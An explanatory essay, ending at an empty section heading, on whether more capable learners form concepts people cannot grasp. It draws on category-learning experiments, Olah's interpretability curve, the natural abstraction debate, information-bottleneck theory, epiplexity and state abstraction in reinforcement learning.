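# Why more capable learners may form abstractions beyond human reach

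## What it means for a concept to be beyond human reach

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some distinctions and discards others. A street map keeps the order of the junctions and leaves out the colour of the houses. The word "dog" keeps what poodles and wolfhounds have in common and leaves out nearly everything else. Neural networks, the trained systems behind current artificial intelligence (AI), also depend on such summaries. The networks form them during training, without anyone writing them in, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they are.

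Researchers disagree about what happens to these summaries as networks grow more capable. Some think the best choice of abstraction depends on the learner's data, computing power, sensors and goals. A system with far more of each would then divide the world more finely than people do, or along different lines. Others think the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, and that capable learners of any kind converge on them. The answer affects whether people can read what an advanced system has learned, and whether they can instruct it using concepts it shares.

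### Eight blocks, many sortings

Suppose there are eight blocks, each large or small, black or white, and square or triangular, with no two alike. Asked to sort them into two groups, one person separates the black blocks from the white ones, and another separates the large from the small. Both have made an abstraction, the first by ignoring size and shape, and the second by ignoring color and shape.

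Roger Shepard and his colleagues built a classic psychology experiment on objects like these. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* (Houser, 2024) explains that there are 70 ways to split the eight objects into two groups of four, though only six differ in structure if we ignore which feature plays which part. If any number of groups is allowed, there are 4,140 ways to sort the objects. Most of these look pointless, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes a common assumption that some classifications are privileged among the perhaps innumerable possible ones. Much of the dispute is about whether that assumption holds, and for whom.

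Suppose a second box of blocks arrives in which most of the black ones are large. A sorter might guess that the blocks came from two workshops, one of which makes mostly large black blocks. Nobody can see which workshop made a block, but it would explain why size and colour go together. The workshop is a latent variable, a quantity in a learner's model that the learner does not observe directly but that explains what it does observe.

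Houser's own model is a small neural network with three input units, one for each feature of a block, and only two units in the middle. The network has to rebuild the block from the activity of those two units, which is its representation of the block. Passing three features through two units loses some detail, and Houser adds an adjustable penalty on precision, which pulls the representation of each block towards what is typical of past blocks. The penalty stands in for a limit on capacity, which is how much a learner can store and compute, whether that limit comes from memory, parameters or time.

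### Three ways to be out of reach

A machine's concepts might refine ours, splitting our categories into finer ones without moving any existing boundaries. Someone who sorts the blocks by colour and then by shape ends up with four groups of two, and merging the groups that share a colour restores the black-and-white sorting. In general, one sorting refines another when each of its groups lies wholly inside a single group of the other. The individual categories in a refinement need not be strange, but there may be too many of them, or the differences between them may be too slight for anyone to have bothered with. The relevant evidence is therefore whether the machine's categories fit inside ours (nesting) and whether a person can learn a given one from examples (teachability).

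Two ways of sorting the same things cross-cut when neither is a finer version of the other, as with colour and size. To show that a machine's categories cross-cut human ones, it is enough to find one pair of items that the machine puts together and people keep apart, and another pair that people put together and the machine keeps apart. If both exist, splitting the categories in one scheme cannot produce the other.

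People often use categories that cut across one another. Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, in *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization*, point out that people can class foods by nutritional content or by social role, and animals by taxonomy or by ecological niche. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, offers counterexamples to some philosophers' view that natural kinds never cut across one another, and argues that this notion of a natural kind does not fit how scientists classify. If Khalidi is right, a machine's categories could cut across ours without either set being mistaken.

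A study of fishermen in Wisconsin gives some idea of how large such a difference is between people. In *Ethnography and Experiments*, Ross and Medin asked 15 Menominee experts and 15 majority-culture experts to sort 44 local species by putting "the fish together that go together". Both groups had typically fished for about 40 years. The majority-culture experts sorted the fish by size and by how desirable they were as a catch. The Menominee experts also used habitat, which can group fish of different sizes together. When the researchers then asked everyone to group the fish that live in the same places, the difference disappeared. When asked how one species affects another, the majority-culture experts at first reported fewer relations than they knew of. Their average for 34 pairs of fish rose from 17.0 to 29.3 when the interviewers slowed the pace. Both groups had the knowledge but differed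 in how habitually they used it.

So people can adopt a cross-cutting scheme they do not already use if they can perceive the distinction it rests on. If the blocks had also differed in magnetism, a machine with a magnetic sensor could have sorted them in a way that no combination of colour, size and shape would reproduce. A difference in spontaneous sorting is therefore not enough to show that a concept is out of reach in this sense; the evidence must show that people cannot perceive the distinction itself.

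The remaining possibility is a concept that people can express in their own terms but cannot hold in mind. The hardest of Shepard's six structures is already partly like this. A block goes in group A if it has an odd number of the three properties "large", "black" and "square". Knowing only one or two of the features gives no clue to the group, so a learner, as Houser puts it, has to memorise all eight answers. Many experiments have replicated the finding that people perform best when a single feature determines the group and worst on this structure. Yet the rule fits in a sentence. With thirty properties, the sentence would be hardly any longer, but the table of answers would have more than a billion rows, and nobody would spot the pattern by looking at it.

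Many useful concepts may be impossible to describe in a short sentence. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) grant that any machine concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They propose coining new words instead. A person who had to explain what a house is at every mention would never form concepts like "houseboat" or "courthouse". Whether new words are enough depends on facts about people, including the limits of working memory. Tests with people are therefore needed to show how short an adequate description can be, and whether someone who has studied it can predict what the machine will do.

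A striking performance does not show which of these cases produced it. In the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move astonished expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflected a general concept that people had not thought of and still do not understand. They may well be right, but the move would look just as surprising whether AlphaGo used a finer version of a familiar idea, a new idea, or a familiar idea plus a very long calculation.

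Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the word "alien" more strictly. They write C_M for the set of concepts a machine can understand and C_H for the set a human interpreter can. A person could acquire some of the concepts in C_M but outside C_H with effort, a good explanation or a translation. Alien concepts are those that are effectively untranslatable, and the definition doesn't specify why the translation fails. Under their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", they conjecture that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and good tools. A weaker version replaces "everything" with "most". They acknowledge that they don't argue for either version, but they say that research into the insides of networks presupposes at least the weaker one, and that if it is false,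 people may come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has.

### Olah's curve

In AI research, the question owes much to a graph that Chris Olah used to suggest how hard networks would be to understand as they grew stronger. In 2019, Olah led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes the graph. Evan Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, who called the account "pretty accurate".

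The interpretability curve starts high with very simple models, such as linear regressions, which have a few coefficients that anyone can read. It then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. This dip was later called the "valley of confused abstractions". The curve then rises. Olah had found that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older, weaker model, and he expected networks to have crisper and more recognisable concepts until they reached roughly human performance. After that, the curve falls again as the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

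"Alien" has a milder meaning here than in Ayonrinde and Jaburi. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, would sit on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. On the downward slope he expected to find abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them but "take more and more effort to understand". He did not mark a point beyond which nobody could understand them. Hubinger was more hopeful. He thought the final drop came from assuming an unaided human, and that interpretability might level off or keep rising for an overseer with AI assistance.

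The curve reflected a hope about how to use AI. Most developers expected to build agents, which act in the world. Olah wanted to keep open another option, which his colleague Nick Cammarata had named "microscope AI". People would train a network only to predict data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and do the acting themselves. Hubinger illustrates the idea with Google Translate. Users normally get only a translation, but with a microscope they could see all the linguistic knowledge inside the system. Olah conceded that such systems would probably not compete with agents. He did think a network could be fully translated into computer code that people could follow, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. The plan depends on people being able to understand the concepts inside the network.

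Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the post, observed that Go players had learned a good deal from the moves and win estimates of superhuman programs but, to his knowledge, nothing from their internals. But in chess, Schut and colleagues have since found new concepts inside the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, as Hewitt and colleagues describe.

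The first dip has less support. In the discussion post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says he is not convinced that it exists in language models. Tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but tiny transformers (the type of network used for language) turned out to be fairly easy, and easier than large ones. Olah answered that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition" and that people should not take it too seriously. He still saw some trend in vision models. A digit recogniser with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard, but models then become easier to understand through AlexNet to InceptionV1. He listed several possible causes besides confused concepts. For example, small models may have memorised quirks of their training data, or they may represent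 more features than they have neurons. The latter is called superposition, and he suspected it was the main factor in language models.

Because of superposition, a network could hold perfectly human concepts and still be hard to understand by inspecting its neurons, so difficulty in reading a network is weak evidence that its concepts are strange. Olah's observations stop at InceptionV1, which is far less capable than the models that are supposed to form alien abstractions, and Olah's claim about those models was a guess.

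### Who expects what

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to whether human concepts can be translated into the terms of a strong AI. Wentworth expects most of them to have a faithful and reasonably short translation, a view he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He has since tried to ground it in "natural latents", variables that can be inferred from any part of a system. In Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he quotes item 33 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of dangers, which describes the AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If that is right, Wentworth argues, people cannot robustly give a machine human values or even get it to follow instructions as they mean them, and interpretability yields rough correlations at best.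 He would then find a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right on this issue at about 10–20%.

Wentworth worries about translating human terms into the machine's, while Olah's microscope requires translation the other way. One can be possible without the other. A machine that sorts the blocks by colour and shape can recover "black" by merging two of its groups, even if people would find its full scheme tedious to learn. If it sorted only by size, it could not recover "black" from its groups.

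Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post is milder than item 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and much more in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a concept that a system with nothing like effort might or might not have. He counts human values and corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction) as heavily reflective.

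## Why more capacity changes which abstractions are best

The theory of data compression gives one reason to expect unfamiliar concepts from a stronger AI. A learner that cannot keep every distinction does best to keep those that matter most for what it is trying to predict. With more capacity, it can keep more distinctions, and the best selection may change. The learner might split its old categories within their existing boundaries, or it might do better to redraw those boundaries.

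### Concepts as lossy compression

Lossy compression shortens a record by permanently discarding part of it. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MP3 files, which save space by leaving out sound frequencies that people generally cannot hear. A file for bats would have to keep different frequencies. On this view, the word "dog" is also a compressed record that keeps most of what people need to predict barking, biting and walks.

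In 2000, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this idea into a mathematical problem, the information bottleneck. The learner has to compress an input as far as possible while keeping what it reveals about a chosen target. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, write the problem like this:

maximise I(Y;T) subject to I(X;T) ≤ λ

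X is the input, Y is the target and T is the learner's representation of the input. The letter I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. So I(Y;T) measures how useful the representation is for predicting the target, and I(X;T) measures how much detail about the input it holds. The limit λ (lambda) is the learner's capacity in bits. The learner computes T from X alone, so T cannot contain any information about the target that the input lacks.

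Suppose the eight blocks are again equally common, and the target is the workshop that made each block. Telling all eight apart takes three bits. If colour is the only clue to the workshop, one bit is enough, and a learner with a three-bit capacity gains nothing by also recording size and shape. But if colour is a strong clue and size a weak one, a learner with one bit should record colour, and a learner with two bits should record size as well.

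When λ is zero, everything falls into a single category. As λ rises, new categories appear at critical values, where an existing category splits in two. The bottleneck lets an input belong to a category with some probability, so between splits, extra capacity only makes the existing categories sharper. In one example that Charvin and colleagues computed, with three possible inputs and three possible targets, the first split came almost immediately and the second when λ was about 0.33.

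Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, studied these thresholds in a version of the problem where the learner minimises I(X;T) − βI(Y;T). The weight β sets how much information about the target counts, and raising it allows a more detailed representation. They found that accuracy jumps at critical values of β and showed that the jumps correspond to the learner starting to learn new classes. At each threshold, the learner picks up the strongest link between input and target that its representation does not yet capture.

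Wu and Fischer tested this on images of handwritten digits from four classes, after corrupting the labels of some classes more than others. The networks learned the classes in order, from the cleanest labels to the noisiest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method predicted nine thresholds. They conjecture that there are always fewer thresholds than classes. If they are right, the target limits how many categories a learner can gain from extra capacity, so a learner that only has to tell ten kinds of photograph apart has no use for an eleventh category, however large it is.

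Language models have a much richer target, the text that comes next. Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, through its training. At first, its representations gained information about the coming text. Later they lost information about the preceding text and slowly approached the bound at which every bit they keep about it is also a bit about the coming text. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters had difficulty with this later stage. A larger network may therefore be better at discarding information, so parameter count is a poor guide to the λ at which a network operates.

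Researchers dispute whether networks in general learn this way. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the two stages in small networks trained on digits. Saxe and colleagues then showed that the second stage can depend on a technical choice in the network's design, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that networks can generalise without that stage. The new estimates are also coarse, since most are calculated from one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and compared with a simplified bound. Even so, models from several families all came close to the bound but compressed differently, probably because their data and training differed. Good compression therefore does not by itself make two learners converge on keeping the same information.

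### A third bin moves every boundary

A simpler problem shows what can happen to the old boundaries. A point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a learner can report its position only by naming the bin that contains it. A listener then guesses the middle of that bin, and the penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the point. For a bin of width w, the average penalty is w²/12.

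With two bins, the best place to cut is 1/2. Each bin is 1/2 wide, so the mean squared error is 1/48, or about 0.0208. With three bins, the best cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the error falls to 1/108, or about 0.0093. A learner that already had two bins could instead keep its cut at 1/2 and split one of the halves in the middle. The mean squared error would then be 1/48 for half of the points and 1/192 for the other half, which gives 5/384 overall, or about 0.0130. This is lower than the error with two bins, but about 40% higher than with the best three.

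A learner that gains room for a third bin should therefore drop the only boundary it had. The points 0.4 and 0.6 share a bin only in the three-bin scheme, while 0.2 and 0.4 share a bin only in the two-bin scheme. The two schemes therefore cross-cut, even though both learners have the same data, goal and measure of error.

With four bins, the best cuts are at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the boundary at 1/2 returns, and merging adjacent bins in pairs restores the two halves. In general, the best scheme with more bins refines the best scheme with fewer only if the larger number of bins is a multiple of the smaller. If there are already two or more bins, adding one moves every cut.

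These shifts matter less when the difference in capacity is large. A learner with 101 bins has no cut at 1/2, but only its middle bin straddles 1/2. Each of the other 100 lies entirely in one half. The learner could therefore recover the two-bin distinction almost perfectly, and this is the direction of translation that concerns Wentworth. Someone with two bins cannot recover the 101 from them, because knowing which half a point is in does not identify its smaller bin.

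### When extra capacity refines

Information theorists call it successive refinement when a description can be made finer without moving its existing boundaries. *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (Kostina and Tuncel, 2017) analyses a scheme in which a sender first transmits a coarse description and then adds to it. The first stage uses one of M₁ labels. The second adds one of M₂/M₁ further labels, rounded down, so that there are at most M₂ combinations. Going from two labels to four leaves two for the second stage, which is enough to split each half of the line. Going from two to three leaves one and a half, which rounds down to one, and a single label adds no information. Much of the theory concerns long batches of inputs that the sender describes together, where the rounding hardly matters.

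A source is successively refinable if describing it coarsely and then adding detail takes no more bits in total than producing the fine description from scratch. Kostina and Tuncel's results recover Equitz and Cover's older test for this, which requires that the coarse description reveal nothing more about the source once the receiver has the fine one. Dividing a range into two equal bins and then into three fails the test, because someone who knows that a point lies in the middle third would still learn something from hearing which half it is in.

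Charvin and colleagues ask the same question about the information bottleneck. They ask whether a learner whose capacity grows from λ₁ to λ₂, while its target stays the same, can build the best representation for λ₂ by adding to the one it already has. They compare this with school, where a course may teach beginners an approximation that advanced students have to unlearn. The approximation may still be the best thing to teach students who won't go further.

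Charvin and colleagues show that the learner never has to unlearn anything when the input and target have a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables), when the input and target each have only two possible values, or when the input fully determines the target. In the last case, the representation used in the proof is just the target with some of its values blanked out at random, and they themselves call it "not very interesting".

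For other cases, they generated small random examples and computed the best representations for a wide range of capacities. Exact refinement often failed, meaning that a later representation did not contain everything in an earlier one. This happened because, between thresholds, the mix of inputs that each category stood for changed as λ grew. When a category split, the new representation could often recover the missing information at once, and the loss dropped sharply.

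The loss was small. Charvin and colleagues measured it as the share of the two representations' combined information about the input that only the coarser one holds. In a typical example, the worst loss for any pair of capacities was around 1%, and the loss never exceeded 5.4% in any example. The largest examples had 20 possible inputs and 10 possible targets, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold for richer problems.

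By the same measure, going from two bins to three loses about 17%. A third of the points fall in the middle bin, where the learner can no longer tell left from right, so it loses a third of a bit out of a total of 1.92 bits. The bins probably do so much worse because they have hard edges and come in whole numbers. A bottleneck representation can assign inputs to categories by degrees and grow by a fraction of a bit.

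The bins prove that extra capacity alone can produce cross-cutting categories. But the bottleneck results suggest that this effect is usually minor, and that a learner with a fixed target mostly refines the categories it has. It would have more categories than we do, with boundaries slightly shifted from ours. A learner that gained capacity and also changed its target could drop our distinctions altogether.

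### Gliders and brute force

The bottleneck limits how much a learner can store about its input, but puts no limit on how long it can calculate. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the calculation. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of some data X in two parts: a program that models the data, and then whatever the program fails to predict. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. If P* is the program that gives the shortest total, then

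S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

The first quantity is the length of the program in bits, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. It measures how much structure a learner with that much time can find in the data. The second, apparent randomness, is the expected number of bits needed to encode what remains unpredictable. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. The output of a good random-number generator has almost no epiplexity for a learner without the time to crack it, but a lot of apparent randomness.

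A learner with more time does not always find more structure. Finzi and colleagues constructed an exception with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. A rule is therefore a table with eight entries, and there are 256 possible rules. Some are dull and others produce what looks like noise. Rule 54 lies in between and produces patterns such as gliders, which travel along the row and collide.

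The researchers trained transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 64 steps later. Some networks had to predict the final row directly. Others, which the researchers call looped models, had to write out intermediate rows first. In the version that turned out to matter, the network produced 16 rows, each four steps after the one before. The researchers varied the networks' width and depth to find the one that gave the shortest two-part description at each level of computing power.

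With little computing power, the direct networks did better. As they received more, their descriptions of the data became shorter overall, while their epiplexity rose. Finzi and colleagues' explanation is that a network that can't simulate every step has to learn shortcuts, such as recognising more kinds of glider and the rules for what happens when they collide. Past a certain threshold, the looped model suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity fell abruptly. It had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it repeatedly. Looped models with two, four or eight stages never gained an advantage, probably because each stage still had to cover many steps and writing out the extra rows took a lot of computing power.

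The fall in epiplexity is an estimate of how much the networks learned, not what they learned, so the claim about gliders is an inference. The change in method also came from one kind of network overtaking another as the best use of the available computing power, not from a single network switching methods.

Even with those reservations, this is a larger change than anything in the bottleneck examples, because splitting the categories in a catalogue of gliders can't produce an eight-entry table. But it gives little support to the idea that the most powerful learners will have the most alien concepts, since anyone can understand Rule 54, even if they lack the patience to look up 4,096 cells in its table. The concepts that people might be unable to grasp belong to the learners below the threshold, whose catalogue keeps growing. Finzi and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the number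 of patterns worth learning in the Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid, grows without limit as the board gets bigger.

They also think that natural data will rarely behave like Rule 54. A simulation of the basic laws of physics might in principle replace everything a model has learned about cats, weather and grammar, but they expect it to require more computation than any physical observer could carry out. They expect that, at realistic levels of computing power, having more will reveal more structure.

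The growth may be slow. Finzi and colleagues combined their measure, epiplexity, with published scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and the amount of training data. When compute is scarce, epiplexity grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.19, so ten times the compute would yield about 55% more structure. For a fixed dataset, the growth eventually levels off. These figures measure only the amount of structure, in bits, so we can't tell from them whether the new structure refines the old concepts or replaces some of them.

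### Human limits and human concepts

If the best abstractions depend on capacity, then human abstractions should reflect human limits. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths, one of Conklin's co-authors, argues that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from limits on time, computation and communication.

People have to learn everything they know in well under a million hours of experience, which is only possible if they start with strong expectations about the world. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk nonstop for over 5,000 years to produce that many words. Each person also has a single brain of fixed power, so they must break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. People need language and teaching because they cannot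 copy the contents of one brain into another.

The Rubik's cube shows how limited computation affects a solution. Researchers have used computers to find the shortest solution from every position, and none takes more than 20 moves. But these solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic look-up table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side. *Less is More* (2025) makes a similar point about the brain, whose tight energy budget restricts working memory. It argues that this restriction is also a design principle that favours simplicity.

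Griffiths concludes that machines without these limits may lack the traits they produced in humans. With enough computation, for instance, a machine would not need subgoals, because it could plan all the way to the end. He thinks this is why the play of some programs has seemed alien to Go experts, who could not identify the goals behind particular moves.

The argument works better for the cube than for Go. No computer can follow every line of play in Go or chess to the end of the game, so the programs still have to rely on general knowledge. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's chess network devotes megabytes to openings, tactics, the relative value of pieces and the like. A machine with looser limits than ours therefore still has a reason to form abstractions. Griffiths gives good grounds for expecting those abstractions to differ from ours, but the cube, where a machine hardly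 needs any, is a poor guide to problems like Go and chess.

Extra resources turned the cube's short booklet into an enormous table, but reduced Rule 54's growing catalogue to a table of eight entries. A system with ample memory can store answers without finding a pattern in them, while one with ample time can work them out afresh from a simple rule. It is therefore hard to predict what concepts a more capable system will form without knowing which resource it has more of.

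The contrast in experience is smaller than it appears from the figures for GPT-3. Griffiths compares evolution to pre-training, the long first phase in which a network learns from a large dataset. If that comparison holds, a newborn already benefits from far more than one lifetime of experience. Some machines will also face human-like limits. A program that has to adapt to a new user must learn from little data, and a space probe has to manage with little power and slow communication with Earth. Griffiths expects such machines to resemble people more closely.

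His argument is also mostly about general traits. It can explain why people prefer a small set of reusable ideas, but it does not determine where the boundary of "dog" should fall. No experiment in the article varies the three limits to see which concepts result.

Communication is the limit that machines can escape most completely, because engineers can copy what one system has learned directly into another. Griffiths mentions a theory that language builds meanings from reusable parts because people have so little time to pass on what they know. Concepts copied directly between machines don't have to fit into sentences. Language models, however, learn from text that people wrote under this limit.

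## How goals decide what a learner ignores

The information bottleneck takes the learner's target as given. A system that acts gets its target from its goal, and two systems with the same data, sensors and capacity may have different goals. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, makes it possible to work out what each can safely ignore.

### What the task lets a learner forget

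A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions and rewards. A state is a full description of the situation, such as the position on a chessboard. Each action earns a reward, which is just a number, and leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total reward the learner can expect from there:

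v_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise, the value of a position is roughly the program's chance of winning from it. The value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then following the policy.

State abstraction means treating different states as one because the difference does not matter for the task. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a learner that must walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. If the hallway is N squares wide and M squares long, there are N × M states. But the learner only needs to know how far down the hallway it is, which leaves M states.

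A difference can fail to matter in several ways. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ranked five of them, from the strictest to the one that discards the most information. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the scheme. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a problem of this kind.

| The learner may merge two states if they share | It can then forget |
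|---|---|
| the reward for each action, and the chances of moving to each merged group | details that never affect any reward |
| the value of each action under every policy | changes in how the world behaves that leave all these values alone |
| the value of each action if the best policy follows | how things would go under worse policies |
| the best action and its value | how bad the other actions are |
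| the best action | how good the situation is |

Each row allows every merger that the row above allows, and sometimes more. A learner that plans with the merged states still finds the best policy under any of the first four rows, but may not under the last. Suppose going left is the best action in two rooms, but earns ten points in one and one point in the other. A learner that has merged the rooms knows to go left in both, but when it plans from the corridor outside, it can't tell which room to enter.

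Walsh, Li and Littman illustrate the differences with a small grid world. The learner has a position, a colour and a counter, and it can spend a turn raising the colour or the counter by one. Neither helps it to collect rewards. It always loses one point for raising the counter, but it loses more for raising the colour when the colour number is already high. If the learner has to preserve the value of every action, it must keep track of its colour. If it only has to preserve the best action and that action's value, its position is enough. If it only has to preserve the best action, it needs just the horizontal coordinate, but planning with that gives a poor policy. The learner can ignore the counter in all three cases.

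The learner could ignore the counter even under the strictest rule, because the counter's setting never affects rewards, directly or indirectly. So the top row of the table preserves only the part of the environment that affects this learner's rewards, although it sounds as if it preserves the whole environment.

### Colour and weight

Suppose two robots each receive objects that are black or white and heavy or light, with all four combinations equally common. Each robot sends every object down a left or a right chute, and the next object arrives at random, regardless of the robot's choice. The first robot earns a point for sending a black object left or a white object right. The second earns a point for sending a heavy object left or a light object right.

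Even the strictest rule lets the colour robot merge a heavy black object and a light black object into one state, because both earn a point on the left and nothing on the right. It ends up with two classes, black and white, while the weight robot ends up with heavy and light. The two groupings cross-cut, as colour and size did for the blocks. A colour robot with a thousand times the memory would still have no reason to record weight, because weight does not affect its points.

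A robot that sorts by colour on some days and by weight on others needs all four combinations of colour and weight, so its scheme refines both the colour-only and the weight-only schemes. Walsh and colleagues use the same idea to prepare a learner for new tasks. Their algorithm solves a sample of tasks, identifies the features that matter in each, and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. They warn that these features may not be enough if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

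When designers combine several goals into a single score, a learner may form a category that none of those goals would have produced alone, rather than a finer version of the old categories. Suppose a robot earns one point for delivering a black object and another for delivering a heavy one, and the points are added. To know what an object is worth, the robot needs three classes: two points, one point and none. The one-point class contains black objects that are light and white objects that are heavy, so it matches neither a colour nor a weight.

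*The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) proves a general version of the two-robot example, using a chain of two compressors. The first receives the input and must keep μ₁ bits of information about one target. The second receives only the first's output and must keep μ₂ bits about another target. Successive refinement here requires each compressor to use as few bits as it would working alone.

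Let the input consist of two independent parts, X₁ and X₂, and let each part be one of the targets. If U₁ is the most economical description for the first target, it contains exactly μ₁ bits about the input, which divide up as follows:

I(X;U₁) = I(X₁;U₁) + I(X₂;U₁|X₁) = μ₁

The first term must equal μ₁ bits, so the second is zero. Since the two parts are independent, U₁ carries no information about X₂, so the second compressor receives none. In the robots' case, one bit is enough for either colour or weight, but not both.

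This problem arises when the targets depend on different aspects of the world. Having different targets isn't enough to cause it, since Yang and colleagues also show that refinement works when the targets are separate noisy copies of the same binary input, as long as the later stages need no more bits than the earlier ones.

Changing a learner's goal can lose far more information than increasing its capacity. By Charvin and colleagues' measure, switching the target from colour to weight loses 50% of the combined information, whereas extra capacity alone lost a few per cent at most in their examples. But independent targets like these are an extreme case. In most real collections of objects, the heavy ones also tend to be large, so a learner whose target is size would keep some information about weight.

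### A model without a picture of the world

A learner that plans ahead needs a model that predicts the reward and next state for each action. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) examines how much of the environment such a model has to capture. It builds on value equivalence, which requires the model to give the same results as the real environment in the calculations used for planning. The basic step adds the immediate reward to γ times the average score of the next state, for a given policy and way of scoring states. If the model has to get this step right for every policy and every possible way of scoring states, it has to be perfect.

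Grimm and colleagues relax the requirement. A model m̃ is a proper value equivalent model for a set of policies Π if

ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value function that the model predicts and v_π is the true one. Even when Π contains every possible policy, many different models usually pass. Any of them is good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The models are free to disagree about anything that does not affect value, such as the background of an image. The colour robot could plan perfectly well with a model in which every object becomes heavy at midnight. The freedom is relative to one reward function, and a robot that started earning points for weight would need a different model.

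MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2020, applies this idea. Its predecessor AlphaZero planned with the true rules of the game, but MuZero learns its own model. One network turns what the program observes into a representation. A second takes a representation and an action, and predicts the next representation and the reward. A third predicts the value of the situation and the policy, meaning how likely the program is to choose each move. Training compares these predictions with the rewards the program received and with the values and moves that its search produced. The training doesn't require MuZero to reconstruct the board or the screen, yet MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also lowers an upper bound on how far its model can be from proper value equivalence.

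de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at what such a model contains. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the state consists of its position and velocity. Although MuZero never had to reproduce these two quantities, its representations largely recovered them. But it had bent and stretched the space. Some states with similar positions and velocities have very different values, because the car can't move directly from one to the other, and MuZero placed these far apart. This looks like evidence that even a learner interested only in reward will recover the true state. MountainCar is a weak test of that, however, because both position and velocity matter for reaching the goal. It contains nothing like the weight of the colour robot's objects, which MuZero could have left out.

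The same study found that MuZero represented situations differently when it predicted them than when it observed them. For a successful run, MuZero first represented each situation as it occurred. Then, given only the starting point and the list of actions, its model predicted the rest. The two sequences of representations should have matched, but nothing in the training forced them to, and they occupied different regions of the representation space.

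*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of the model that MuZero learns. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted reward almost perfectly for the first few steps, but the errors grew further ahead, even when each agent followed its own policy. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

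He and colleagues then let the agents search without the learned policy suggesting moves. This worked to some extent for the cart, though much less well than searching with a perfect model. It failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. The learned policy normally hides this problem by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

So MuZero's model is less complete than the theory of value equivalence requires. Its errors depend on the agent's habits as well as its rewards, since the agent gets little practice at predicting the results of actions it never takes. These errors probably reflect gaps in knowledge more than unfamiliar concepts. The study by He and colleagues measured predicted rewards and did not examine what concepts the models use.

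### What a general agent has to know

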